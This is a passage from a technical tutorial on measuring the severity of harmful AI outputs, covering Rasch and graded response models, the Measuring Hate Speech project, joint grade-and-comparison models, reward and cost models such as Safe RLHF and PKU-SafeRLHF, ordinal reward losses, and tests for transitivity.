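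A plain mean is good enough when differences in annotators' strictness have little effect on it. If every annotator grades every output, each output gets the same mix of strict and lenient people. Assigning annotators at random also works if each output gets enough of them. If strictness has a standard deviation of one logit, the average strictness of four random annotators has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and the average for 25 has a standard deviation of 0.2. Unequal steps between grades don't change which AI model ranks higher if the same model has the larger share at every cut, as explained earlier. A plain mean is least trustworthy when each output has only two or three annotators, or when most grades are at one end of the scale, as they were in OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5.

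### Rasch models

*Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) describes three classes of ordinal models. Cumulative models split the grades into those below a given grade and those at or above it. Sequential models assume that a rating starts at the lowest grade and moves up one grade at a time until it stops, so they may suit a rubric that annotators read upwards until a description no longer applies. Adjacent-category models compare each grade only with the one below it.

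Rasch models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, belong to the adjacent-category class when the answers are grades. The many-facet Rasch model has a separate term for each influence, or facet, on a grade. When annotator j answers question q about output i, the log-odds of grade k rather than grade k − 1 are

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θᵢ + sⱼ − δ_q − τ_qk.

The new term, δ_q, is the difficulty of the question. "Could following this kill someone?" is a difficult question because few outputs get a high grade on it, while "Does this leave anything out?" is an easy one. The steps between grades, τ_qk, can differ between questions, so questions don't all need the same set of grades. This version of the Rasch model is called the partial credit model.

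Here τ marks the point where two neighbouring grades are equally likely, regardless of the other grades, so it has a different meaning from τ in the cumulative model. With θ + s = 0, no question term, and τ values of −1, 0.5 and 2, the cumulative model gives grades 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.27, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.12. The Rasch model gives 0.18, 0.49, 0.29 and 0.04. The two models can often describe the same data about equally well, but an analyst can't use thresholds from one in the other.

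Thresholds in a cumulative model always rise, because an output can't be more likely to get at least a 2 than at least a 1, but the steps in a Rasch model can be out of order. Suppose the step from 1 to 2 is at 1.5 and the step from 2 to 3 is at 0.5. An output at 1.0 is equally likely to get a 1 or a 3, and less likely to get a 2. Grade 2 isn't the most likely grade anywhere on the scale. This usually suggests that annotators don't treat it as a distinct level of severity. But it can also happen because the grade is narrow and therefore rare, even if annotators give it to outputs of the right severity, so the analyst should look at the outputs that got it before deciding.

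The graded response model is an alternative for studies with several questions. It is a cumulative model in which each question also has its own discrimination, a_q:

ln(P(grade ≥ k) / P(grade < k)) = a_q(θᵢ − b_qk),

where b_qk is the threshold for grade k on question q. A question with high discrimination separates mild outputs from severe ones sharply, and its answers count for more in the final score. The Rasch model gives every question the same discrimination.

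This difference affects what "difficult" means. For example, one yes/no question might have a discrimination of 0.5 and a threshold of 0, while another has a discrimination of 2 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Severity of the output | "Yes" to the question with a = 0.5 | "Yes" to the question with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% |

The sharper question is harder for a mild output to "pass" and easier for a severe one, so the order of difficulty depends on the output's severity. In a Rasch model, the order is the same at every severity. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, rejected the graded response model for their hate speech scale for this reason. They wanted each question to keep the same meaning whichever comments people graded.

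### Making the data fit the model

Statisticians normally choose a model to suit their data, but followers of Rasch keep the model and rewrite or drop any question that doesn't fit it. They treat a poor fit as information about the questions, the annotators or the definition of what is being graded, as *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains.

A severity score should not depend on which annotators or questions produced it, just as a kilogram should mean the same on any shop's scales. This property is called invariance. Rasch models help with this because, if the same annotators answer the same questions about every output, an output's total grade contains all the information the model needs to place it on the scale. The scores then rank the outputs in the same order as the totals, and fitting the model affects only the distances between them.

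That feature can rank a less harmful output above a more harmful one. Suppose annotators answer yes or no to whether an output is rude, whether it is insulting, and whether it could help someone commit murder. A vulgar joke gets two yeses and a politely written guide to poisoning gets one, so the joke gets the higher score. The question about murder is by far the most difficult, but a question's difficulty doesn't increase its weight when everyone answers the same questions.

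A Rasch analyst would reply that the guide to poisoning doesn't fit the model. Under the model, an output that gets a yes on the hardest question should also get a yes on the easier ones, so the mismatch shows that rudeness and danger don't belong on one scale. That is a good reason to split the scale in two, but not to drop the question about murder, even though dropping it would also improve the fit.

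Critics object for a similar reason to removing annotators. The usual test for an annotator is the infit mean-square,

infit = sum of squared differences between actual and expected grades / the sum that the model predicts.

The expected infit is 1. If an annotator's squared differences add up to 24 and the model predicts 12, the infit is 2, so the grades are twice as noisy as predicted. An infit far below 1 means that the grades are too regular, as when an annotator gives almost every output the same grade.

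A person can have a high infit because they clicked at random or because they know something the others don't. If a model is built mostly on laypeople's grades, a pharmacist who gives D the top grade and isn't worried by answers that alarm everyone else will look like a noisy rater. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021), a study with 170 annotators, found that judgements of hate speech had several dimensions and varied with the annotators' age and personality. If people differ systematically in which aspects they care about, removing those with a high infit may exclude a point of view from the scale.

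The Rasch approach is most useful as a set of warnings. When an annotator has a high infit, a team can check, for instance, whether the odd grades are scattered or concentrated on one kind of output. Scattered odd grades suggest carelessness, and the team can fairly exclude them. If the odd grades follow a pattern, the team should keep them and report the disagreement, perhaps with statistics that don't assume a common latent scale.

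### The Measuring Hate Speech project

The largest application of these ideas to harmful text is the Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers recruited 11,143 annotators in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to grade 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The comments date from 2019 and were written by people, not AI models.

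Kennedy and colleagues began with a theoretical scale of eight levels of speech, from support for a group, through neutral remarks, bias, hostility, dehumanization and threats of violence, to calls for genocide. They chose example comments for each level to form a reference set that served as anchors.

Hate speech makes up less than 1% of online comments, so almost all the comments in a random sample would have been harmless. The researchers used prediction models to estimate how hateful each comment was and oversampled those that were probably hateful or supportive. Each comment still had some chance of selection, because picking comments by slurs alone would have missed hatred expressed in other words.

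Each annotator graded 26 comments, six of them from the reference set, and most comments went to four annotators. This deliberate overlap connected all annotators in one network, with at most six links between any two annotators or comments, so the model could put everyone's strictness on one scale. The reference comments, which received 500 to 1,200 reviews each, also ensured that every annotator saw the full range of severity.

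Annotators first graded the comment's sentiment, then said whether it was about a group defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender. If it was, they also answered questions about how the comment treated that group. The scale has ten questions. Nine have five possible answers, and the tenth, whether the comment is hate speech, has three (yes, no or unclear). The table below gives each question's difficulty, taken from Kennedy and colleagues, and its number of grades before and after merging, taken from *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022).

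| Question about the comment | Difficulty in logits | Grades before merging | Grades after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 | 5 | 5 |
| Respect or disrespect | −2.26 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking or defending the group | −1.10 | 5 | 4 |
| Insulting | −0.94 | 5 | 4 |
| Calling the group inferior or superior | −0.51 | 5 | 2 |
| Dehumanizing | 0.61 | 5 | 2 |
| Humiliating | 0.63 | 5 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 3 | 2 |
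| Calling for violence | 2.22 | 5 | 2 |
| Calling for mass killing | 3.11 | 5 | 2 |

The two columns probably come from slightly different analyses. The totals Kennedy and colleagues describe range from 0 to 32, but the merged grades listed here add up to at most 21.

The order of difficulty is close to what the theory predicted. Comments easily get a high grade for disrespect, but only the most extreme get a high grade for mass killing.

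The researchers merged grades because people didn't use some of them in order. It isn't clear how "disagree" differs from "strongly disagree" when the question is whether a comment calls for genocide, and Kennedy and colleagues admit that the wording was ambiguous. Questions about extreme content lost the most grades. Agreement between annotators was weak before the merging, which raised it on every question. A severity study could avoid much of this by offering only yes or no for questions such as "Does the answer invent a source?"

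The researchers also removed 24% of the annotators, leaving 8,472. They excluded anyone with an infit below 0.37 or above 1.9, and anyone who had linked fewer than 20% of their comments to a group. On the second measure, most annotators clustered around 73%, and a smaller cluster was around 4%. Annotators who reported no group could skip most of the questions, so the smaller cluster probably contained people in a hurry.

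Kennedy and colleagues report that further checks, such as for unusual speed or a location outside the United States, reduced the number of annotators to 7,619. Sachdeva and colleagues give final figures of 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments, so the two accounts differ on how many people's ratings the scale is based on.

Most of these exclusions are sensible, but the researchers also removed annotators with extreme strictness, which is odd because a main attraction of the model is that it corrects for strictness. "Severity" in these papers is the reverse of strictness as used here, so an annotator with high "severity" is reluctant to call a comment hateful.

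After the exclusions and merging, all ten questions fitted the model well. Their infit values lay between 0.85 and 1.10, within the researchers' accepted range of 0.7 to 1.3. This good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had chosen the annotators and the grades partly to improve it. A stricter test would keep these choices fixed and check the fit on new comments graded by new people.

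The comment scores had a reliability of 0.94, where 1 means no noise. Two features of the study probably raise this figure. The sample contains far more extreme comments than an ordinary sample would, which makes comments easier to tell apart. The model also treats a person's ten answers about one comment as independent evidence, although the answers on violence and mass killing have a correlation of 0.93 and partly repeat each other. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a model that accounted for the links between these answers would estimate reliability more accurately.

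The reference set provides a more independent check. Average scores rose from level to level as the theory predicted, but hostility and dehumanization came out close together, as did violence and genocide. The researchers' examples of violence and genocide score 2.55 and 2.69. Most people would consider a call to exterminate a group much worse than a threat against one person, so the small gap is another sign that logits don't measure harm. The researchers considered merging these levels. For a severity scale, it would be better to add questions that separate them, such as how many people the text threatens.

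The questions about violence and mass killing also correlate only weakly with the others. A single score may therefore mix contempt for a group with incitement to attack it.

Even so, the score contains information that a yes/no label lacks. Kennedy and colleagues compared it with the share of annotators who had called a comment hate speech. The correlation was 0.60, so the share explained only 36% of the variation in the scores. Some of the remaining variation is detail that the label misses, though some may exist because the score and the label measure different things.

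Teams that grade AI outputs can copy the design more easily than the scale. Answers A to D would get almost identical scores on the ten questions, because none of the answers is about a group of people. Sachdeva and Boudol reused the scale to measure how strict language models are as annotators, but they had the models grade comments from the original collection.

### Fitting grades and comparisons together

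Grades show the level of severity but separate similar outputs poorly, while comparisons do the opposite. A joint model uses both to estimate one set of positions. The grades follow the cumulative model, and the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with an extra factor:

ln(P(i worse than m) / P(m worse than i)) = b(θᵢ − θₘ).

The same θ appears in both formulas. The analyst adds the log-likelihood of the comparisons to that of the grades and looks for the values of θ, s, τ and b that maximize the total.

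The factor b accounts for the fact that the two formats can have different amounts of noise. If annotators discriminate twice as well when they see two outputs side by side, b is 2, and a gap of two logits in the comparisons corresponds to one logit in the grades. Setting b to 1 would then exaggerate the differences between the outputs that annotators compared. To estimate b, the team needs outputs that have both grades and comparisons and cover a good range of severity.

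*From Pairwise Comparisons and Rating to a Unified Quality Scale* (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that combines ratings with pairwise comparisons, mainly for judging image quality. It uses Thurstone's model for the comparisons and assumes that ratings rise linearly with quality, apart from random error. The method can also merge existing datasets, for example when one laboratory collected ratings and another collected comparisons of some of the same images. For severity, thresholds are safer than a straight line because the steps between grades are probably unequal.

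To see what each format contributes, suppose ten annotators grade both C and D, and ten others compare C with D. Assume that the thresholds and each annotator's strictness are already known, and that b is 1.

| Evidence | Estimated gap between D and C | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 grades | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 10 comparisons, 7 of them calling D worse | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The joint estimate weights each source by its precision, so it is closer to the estimate from the comparisons. Both formats required annotators to read 20 answers, but the comparisons gave a more precise estimate of the gap between the two answers. Only the grades determine the level of both answers on the scale.

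A joint model is reliable only if both formats measure the same thing. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the dense answer won its comparison but got a poor grade. A joint model would place such an answer somewhere in between, at a position that neither group's ratings support. To catch this, the analyst can first fit the two formats separately and plot one set of scores against the other. The points should lie near a straight line, or near two parallel lines if the comparisons form two unconnected groups. If certain kinds of output, such as confident answers with wrong doses, consistently lie off the line, the team should find out why before combining the data.

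## Training reward models on severity judgements

The models described so far score only the outputs that annotators have judged. Developers training a chatbot need scores for millions of new answers, which a reward model can supply. Developers fit this neural network to the same kinds of judgements, and it then returns a number for any text.

### From fixed outputs to any text

To build a reward model, developers usually start from a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives each answer its own score, which it can adjust freely. A reward model instead computes the score s(x, y) from the prompt x and the answer y, and training adjusts the network's weights, which all the scores depend on.

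The rest of the Bradley–Terry model stays the same. For each comparison, the loss is

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−gap)),

where the gap is the score of the answer that annotators judged worse minus the score of the other answer. Minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the likelihood. A gap of 2 means that the model gave the annotators' choice a probability of 0.881, so the loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.127. With equal scores the loss is 0.693, and with a gap of 2 in the wrong direction it is 2.127. Pairs that the model gets wrong change the weights most.

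Most reward models give better answers higher scores. Here a higher score means a more harmful or deceptive answer, so a developer would subtract it from the reward.

A reward model uses the same weights to score every answer, so one trained on many comparisons in which an invented doctor made an answer worse may also give a high severity score to an answer that invents a pharmacist. It may instead have learned something irrelevant, such as that long answers are worse, so developers test it on comparisons they kept out of training. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, that the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent circular judgements or distinguish between annotators with different values.

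### Scores from different prompts

Comparisons within groups don't determine how far apart the groups are on the scale, and in reward-model data every prompt can be its own group.

Suppose a model scores two answers to a medical question at 0 and 2, and two answers to a question about fraud at 5 and 7. Annotators judged the higher-scoring answer worse in both pairs. Each gap is 2, so the total loss is 0.254, and adding the same number to both fraud scores doesn't change it.

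| Medicine answers | Fraud answers | Loss from the two pairs | Extra loss from one comparison across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 5, 7 | 0.254 | 3.049 |
| 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0.254 | 0.127 |
| 0, 2 | −5, −3 | 0.254 | 0.001 |

Both fraud answers look worse than both medicine answers in the first row and milder in the last. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt fit both rows equally well.

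This does no damage in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a developer adjusts a language model so that high-reward answers become more likely. In the usual version, which Raheja and Pochhi describe, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / β),

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The probabilities for one prompt must add up to 1, so a constant added to all of that prompt's rewards cancels. The constant does matter to a developer who blocks every answer with a score above 4, or who averages severity scores over many prompts.

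A real network computes all the scores with the same weights, so it doesn't have a separate constant for each prompt. This makes some score differences between prompts informative. If inventing a source makes answers worse in thousands of prompts, the network can add about the same amount for it everywhere. But comparing answers to the same prompt can't show how much to add for something they all share, such as the topic of a question about a dangerous drug. The network still adds some amount for the topic, which depends on its starting weights and on what it learned from other features.

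A team can check whether a reward model's score differences between prompts are meaningful by training it twice with different random seeds. If the two runs agree on the score gaps between responses to the same prompt but not on the differences between prompts, the differences between prompts are probably accidents of training. If the runs agree on both, that is weaker evidence that the differences are meaningful, because both runs may start from the same language model and share its biases.

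Comparisons across prompts address the problem directly. The last column of the table covers the case where annotators judge the worse medicine answer more severe than the milder fraud answer. The first set of scores then has a high loss. As before, a single comparison is not enough, but the team doesn't need to compare every pair of prompts, because the network can learn how much topics matter from a sample of pairs.

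An option that takes less work is to include the same short refusal among the answers to every prompt and subtract its score from the others. This assumes that refusing is equally harmless for every prompt, which is false when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

### A zero from safe and unsafe labels

Absolute labels can also fix the level of the scores. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers labelled each answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared answers to the same prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and trained a cost model, in which higher scores mean more harm, on the harmlessness comparisons and the labels. The cost model's loss for a pair is

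−ln L(C₁ − C₂) − ln L(h₁C₁) − ln L(h₂C₂).

Here L is the logistic function, C₁ is the cost of the answer judged more harmful, and C₂ is the cost of the other. The label h is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe ones below it.

In the fraud example, the labels determine the level of the scores. If the milder answer is labelled safe and the other unsafe, the labels add 5.01 to the loss for scores of 5 and 7, 0.82 for scores of 0 and 2, and 0.63 for scores of −1 and 1, which is the lowest possible for a gap of 2.

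The whole loss still follows the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers imagine an extra answer that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labelling an answer unsafe then means judging it worse than this imaginary answer, which serves as a common reference point for all prompts.

The labels do not determine how far above zero an unsafe answer's score should be. If both fraud answers are unsafe, raising both scores always reduces the loss, and only the other data and the shared weights limit how far they rise. An answer that is obviously unsafe but does little damage may get a high score because nobody would call it safe.

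On held-out data from three rounds of training, the cost models ordered 74% to 76% of pairs correctly. That is reasonable, since crowdworkers agreed with one another on only 66.5% of safety judgements. The models also correctly classified 96% of answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, and 85% to 86% in the later ones. The drop may reflect harder prompts, since the researchers began adding prompts in the second round that they had written to provoke harmful answers.

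The pairwise term also appears to be useful. When the researchers used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less.

The zero on the cost scale matters because training maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on cost. The researchers first required every answer to have a cost of at most zero, then limited only the average cost because the stricter rule was too hard to enforce. A multiplier on cost rose when the average was above the limit and fell when it was below. Over three rounds, the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%.

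A limit on the average harm score is a poor fit for severe harm. If nine answers score −1 and one scores 8, the average is −0.1, which still meets a limit of zero. The researchers can tighten the limit by adding a constant, but safe answers still offset dangerous ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit.

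### Severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF

A safe/unsafe label doesn't distinguish an answer that could cause stomach pain from one that could cause death. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset that adds severity levels. It has about 265,000 answers to 44,600 prompts, and all the answers came from small chatbots built on Meta's Llama models. Annotators, with help from AI, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, marked which of 19 categories of harm applied, and gave each unsafe answer one of three severity levels.

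| Level | Definition, shortened | Share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Short-term harm to individuals, who recover without outside help | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Usually illegal; severe harm to individuals or limited harm to groups; needs professional or government help | 72.5% |
| Severe | Widespread, lasting harm, often to groups; needs national or international resources | 14% |

These definitions combine the size of an injury, the number of victims, legality and the response required. Answers C and D, which put some readers in hospital, would probably count as moderate. An answer that kills one reader might also count as moderate, since the severe level mostly concerns groups. Nearly three quarters of unsafe answers fall in the middle level, so the scale separates unsafe answers only roughly. Ji and colleagues also say that medicine and other high-risk fields need extra labels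 from specialists.

The dataset contains 166,800 preference judgements. For some, annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and for others they made one overall choice. *Safe RLHF* had already found that crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements when they judged the two separately, but on only 61.7% of overall choices, which require each person to weigh safety against helpfulness.

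Ji and colleagues trained three small chatbots on each kind of judgement and compared every trained model with its original version.

| Chatbot | Harmlessness win rate, overall choices | Harmlessness win rate, separate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate judgements did better each time and also gave higher win rates for helpfulness. But the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning with the overall choices and the cost-limited method with the separate judgements, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the judgements rather than the method.

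Ji and colleagues used the severity levels to train a different model, a filter that predicts whether an answer is unsafe and how severe it is. The filter separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy. They report that it identified the severity of unsafe answers with 85% accuracy, but this figure must include safe answers too, because the filter correctly labelled 47% of the minor cases, 85% of the moderate ones and 64% of the severe ones. Those rates can't average 85% unless nearly every case is moderate. More than a third of severe answers got the wrong label, which is a serious weakness if the filter is supposed to treat them differently.

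The cost model used only the safe/unsafe labels. Ji and colleagues compared its scores with separate human safety grades and found that the scores rose as graded safety fell. A score of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, which was also the border between unsafe and safe on the human scale. This supports the model's zero point and the general direction of its scale, but not the distances between scores.

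A team could add severity levels to the cost model by replacing its safe/unsafe terms with the cumulative logit model described earlier. The border between safe and minor harm would stay at zero, and training would estimate two more thresholds, for moderate and severe harm. The scores of two unsafe answers could then no longer drift upwards together unless both answers were severe.

### Graded comparisons

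Annotators can also rate how much worse one answer is than the other. Meta used these ratings to train the reward models for Llama 2 (2023), subtracting a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores in the loss. In one version, the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a gap of 2, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.127 to 1.313, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

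Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose these margins by hand, without basing them on a model of human judgement. They make the same objection to multiplying the loss by a number for each grade, and to soft labels, which replace each grade with a chosen probability. Soft labels also fix the distances, though less visibly. The loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for a probability of 0.95, and at a gap of 1.1 for a probability of 0.75.

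Their alternative is ordinal regression on the gap between two answers. With grades from −3 (the first answer is much milder) to 3 (it is much worse), the cumulative logit model becomes

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(gap − ζₖ)),

where ζₖ is the threshold for grade k. The probability of one grade is the difference between two neighbouring values, and the loss is minus its logarithm. Suppose the thresholds for grades 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A gap of 2 then gives these grades probabilities of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.27, and the remaining 0.18 covers "equal" and choices in the other direction. Training estimates the thresholds together with the network's weights, so nobody has to decide in advance how much further apart "much worse" is than "slightly worse".

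In the symmetric version, the thresholds for the negative grades mirror those for the positive ones, which is sensible when annotators see the two answers in random order.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters as reward models on each of two datasets with seven grades. They tested how often each reward model preferred the correct answer in two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench. The table shows the average of their published safety results over the six combinations of model and dataset.

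| Method | RM-Bench, safety | RewardBench, safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 0.777 | 0.767 |
| Loss multiplied by grade | 0.751 | 0.768 |
| Soft labels | 0.716 | 0.699 |
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 0.822 | 0.770 |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Penalty for each threshold on the wrong side | 0.719 | 0.716 |

The symmetric ordinal model had the best safety score in five of six combinations on RM-Bench but only two of six on RewardBench, where its average is nearly equal to those of two older methods. The differences are also uncertain, because the same method, language model and dataset score 0.907 for safety on RM-Bench in one of the paper's tables and 0.873 in another. The evidence modestly favours the symmetric model but gives no reason to prefer ordinal methods in general for safety. The training grades also described how much better one answer was, which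 is different from how much more harmful the other was.

Another experiment tested the effect of errors in the grades. When the researchers moved every training grade one step up or down, the safety score fell from 0.897 to 0.853 on RewardBench and barely changed on RM-Bench. They call this a systematic shift, but the direction was random for each grade. The result therefore suggests that careless grading does limited harm, but it provides little evidence about the effect of annotators who always exaggerate.

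Graded comparisons don't make scores comparable across prompts. "Much worse" still describes the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves this loss unchanged as well.

### Error sizes and the unit of score

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the symmetric ordinal model with a plain Bradley–Terry reward model on all of RewardBench. The plain model put 433 pairs in the wrong order and the ordinal model put 282, or 35% fewer. In these pairs, the worse answer outscored the better one by an average of 3.827 under the plain model and 0.501 under the ordinal one, which the researchers describe as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors.

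Multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 leaves every pair in the same order, so the number of errors doesn't change. But the mean error margin, which averages raw differences between scores, becomes ten times as large. The two models' averages are therefore comparable only if both models' scores are in the same unit.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if an ordinal model sorts every training example correctly, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always reduces the loss. Training would therefore inflate the scores indefinitely. To prevent this, they added a penalty on the squares of the thresholds, which also holds down the scores. Scores kept growing in a separate run without the penalty, but with it, scores on test data settled at about 0 to 2 for preferred answers and −1 to −2 for the others.

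A plain Bradley–Terry model also reduces its loss by scaling up its scores once it has sorted the training pairs correctly. This penalty could not prevent this because the model has no thresholds.

The plain model's largest error margins were about 20 and the ordinal model's about 2.5, roughly five times the mean in both cases. This pattern would be expected if one set of margins were the other multiplied by a constant, but real improvements could also produce it, so the shapes of the two distributions don't show which explanation is right.

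A fairer test would divide each mean error margin by the same model's mean gap on the pairs it ranked correctly. If those gaps averaged 10 for the plain model and 1.3 for the ordinal one, both ratios would be about 0.38, and the improvement in error size would disappear. The paper doesn't report these gaps.

Large raw margins can still be a fault. In a plain Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3.827 should mean 98% confidence, so anyone who reads the scores as probabilities will often be badly misled. Dividing all the scores by a constant could remove much of this overconfidence without any graded comparisons. In reinforcement learning, increasing β has the same effect, since only the ratio of reward to β matters.

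Another experiment in the paper provides better evidence because it measures prediction error in grades. The researchers froze the scores of models trained with the three older methods, then fitted thresholds to them to adjust for each model's unit. On 448 test pairs, the older models' predictions were off by 1.7 to 2.7 grades on average, and the ordinal model's by 1.1. Training with ordinal grades therefore seems to help a model predict how strong a preference is. The experiment left out the plain Bradley–Terry model, so the 87% figure remains unconfirmed, and the reduction from 433 errors to 282 is safer to quote.

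### Scores tied to quality levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the grades on individual answers instead of on the gap between them. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every score from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model already assigns to those digits as the next word. The probability that one answer beats another is

P(first > second) = Σₖ P(first = k) · P(second < k),

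and the loss is minus its logarithm. If the scores were continuous and followed an extreme value distribution with a fixed shape, this would be the Bradley–Terry model again.

The formula works for severity grades too. Suppose a model gives C probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for grades 1, 2 and 3, and gives D probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. D is worse with probability 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.48, C is worse with probability 0.16, and they tie with probability 0.36. A wide or two-peaked distribution can also show that the model is unsure or that annotators disagreed, which a single number would not show.

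Comparisons alone still don't give the numbers a fixed meaning. The loss pushes the preferred answer's probabilities towards a score of 9 and the other's towards 1, even if both answers are good. The researchers added labels for some answers. Training steers answers labelled "bad" towards scores of 1 to 3, "normal" ones towards 4 to 6, and "good" ones towards 7 to 9. Training can also use pairs that have only a comparison, so a team doesn't have to label everything.

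The researchers tested the effect of labels on 100 good and 100 bad answers chosen by experts. Without labels, the model mostly scored the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below, but with labels it scored them within the intended ranges. On RewardBench, the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

The labels did not consistently improve the ranking of answers. For the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers suspect the cause was noise in the labels, most of which came from an AI and were lightly corrected by people.

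These labels describe general quality, so a team measuring severity would have to replace them with grades from its own rubric. Those grades would help most on prompts where every answer is dangerous. If annotators compare C only with an answer that gives ten times the safe dose, they will always judge C milder, and training on comparisons alone will push C's score towards the harmless end of the scale. A rubric grade would keep C's score among those of answers that put people in hospital.

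## Testing whether judgements are transitive

Every scale described so far, from a Bradley–Terry fit to a reward model, gives each output a single position. Such a scale can't represent circular judgements, in which A is rated worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The fitted scores may not show these cycles, so a team has to look for them in the judgements themselves.

### Weak and strong transitivity

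People don't make the same choice every time, so researchers define transitivity with probabilities. Suppose annotators call C worse than B at least half the time, and D worse than C at least half the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out three conditions on the remaining pair, D and B.

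| Condition | P(D worse than B) must be at least | Minimum if the other two are 0.8 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | one half | 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | the smaller of the other two probabilities | 0.7 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | the larger of the other two probabilities | 0.8 |

The weak condition is enough to put the outputs in order. The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong condition. On the model's scale, the distance from B to D is the sum of the distances from B to C and from C to D. Neither of these is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either, and a larger distance means a higher probability. The model also fixes the third probability at exactly 0.90, because odds multiply along a chain.

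Judgements can meet the weak condition and fail the strong one. C and D differ only in the invented doctor, so 95% of annotators might call D worse than C. If 80% also call each of them worse than B, the order B, C, D is clear, but no set of scores fits all three percentages.

Sometimes the fitted order is also wrong. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example that carries over to the medicine answers. Suppose annotators compare each pair 100 times and call D worse than C 60 times, D worse than B 60 times, and C worse than B 88 times. Most judgements in both of D's pairs call D worse. But C is called worse 40 + 88 = 128 times in total and D only 120 times, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks C as the most severe. Xing attributes this to limited attention. A share near 50% can mean that two outputs are about equally bad, or that most annotators missed a large difference,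 such as a nonexistent doctor in one answer.

### How a cycle disappears

Suppose annotators compare each pair of answers B, C and D ten times, and judge C worse than B, D worse than C, and B worse than D seven times each. Each answer is then judged worse 7 + 3 = 10 times in total, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

The pattern reappears when the team compares the predicted counts with the observed ones. A standard measure of misfit is

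G² = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / predicted),

which comes to 4.9 here. Three pairs minus two free scores leaves one degree of freedom, and chance alone would produce a misfit this large about 3% of the time. That is fair evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. It is weaker evidence of a cycle, which requires a true majority in all three pairs, because a fair coin lands heads at least 7 times in 10 about 17% of the time. With 21 out of 30 in each pair, that figure falls to 2%.

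### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith published a way to count circular triads when one annotator has judged every pair of outputs once. A circular triad is a set of three outputs in which the annotator judged A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

A fifth medicine answer, E, gives ten times the safe dose. One annotator judges E worse than the other four, A worse than B, B worse than D, C worse than A and B, and D worse than A and C. If an answer wins each time it is judged worse, E has 4 wins, C and D have 2 each, and A and B have 1 each.

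In a triad without a circle, one output beats both of the others. An output with w wins is therefore at the top of w(w − 1)/2 such triads. Subtracting these from all the triads leaves the circular ones:

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2 = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2.

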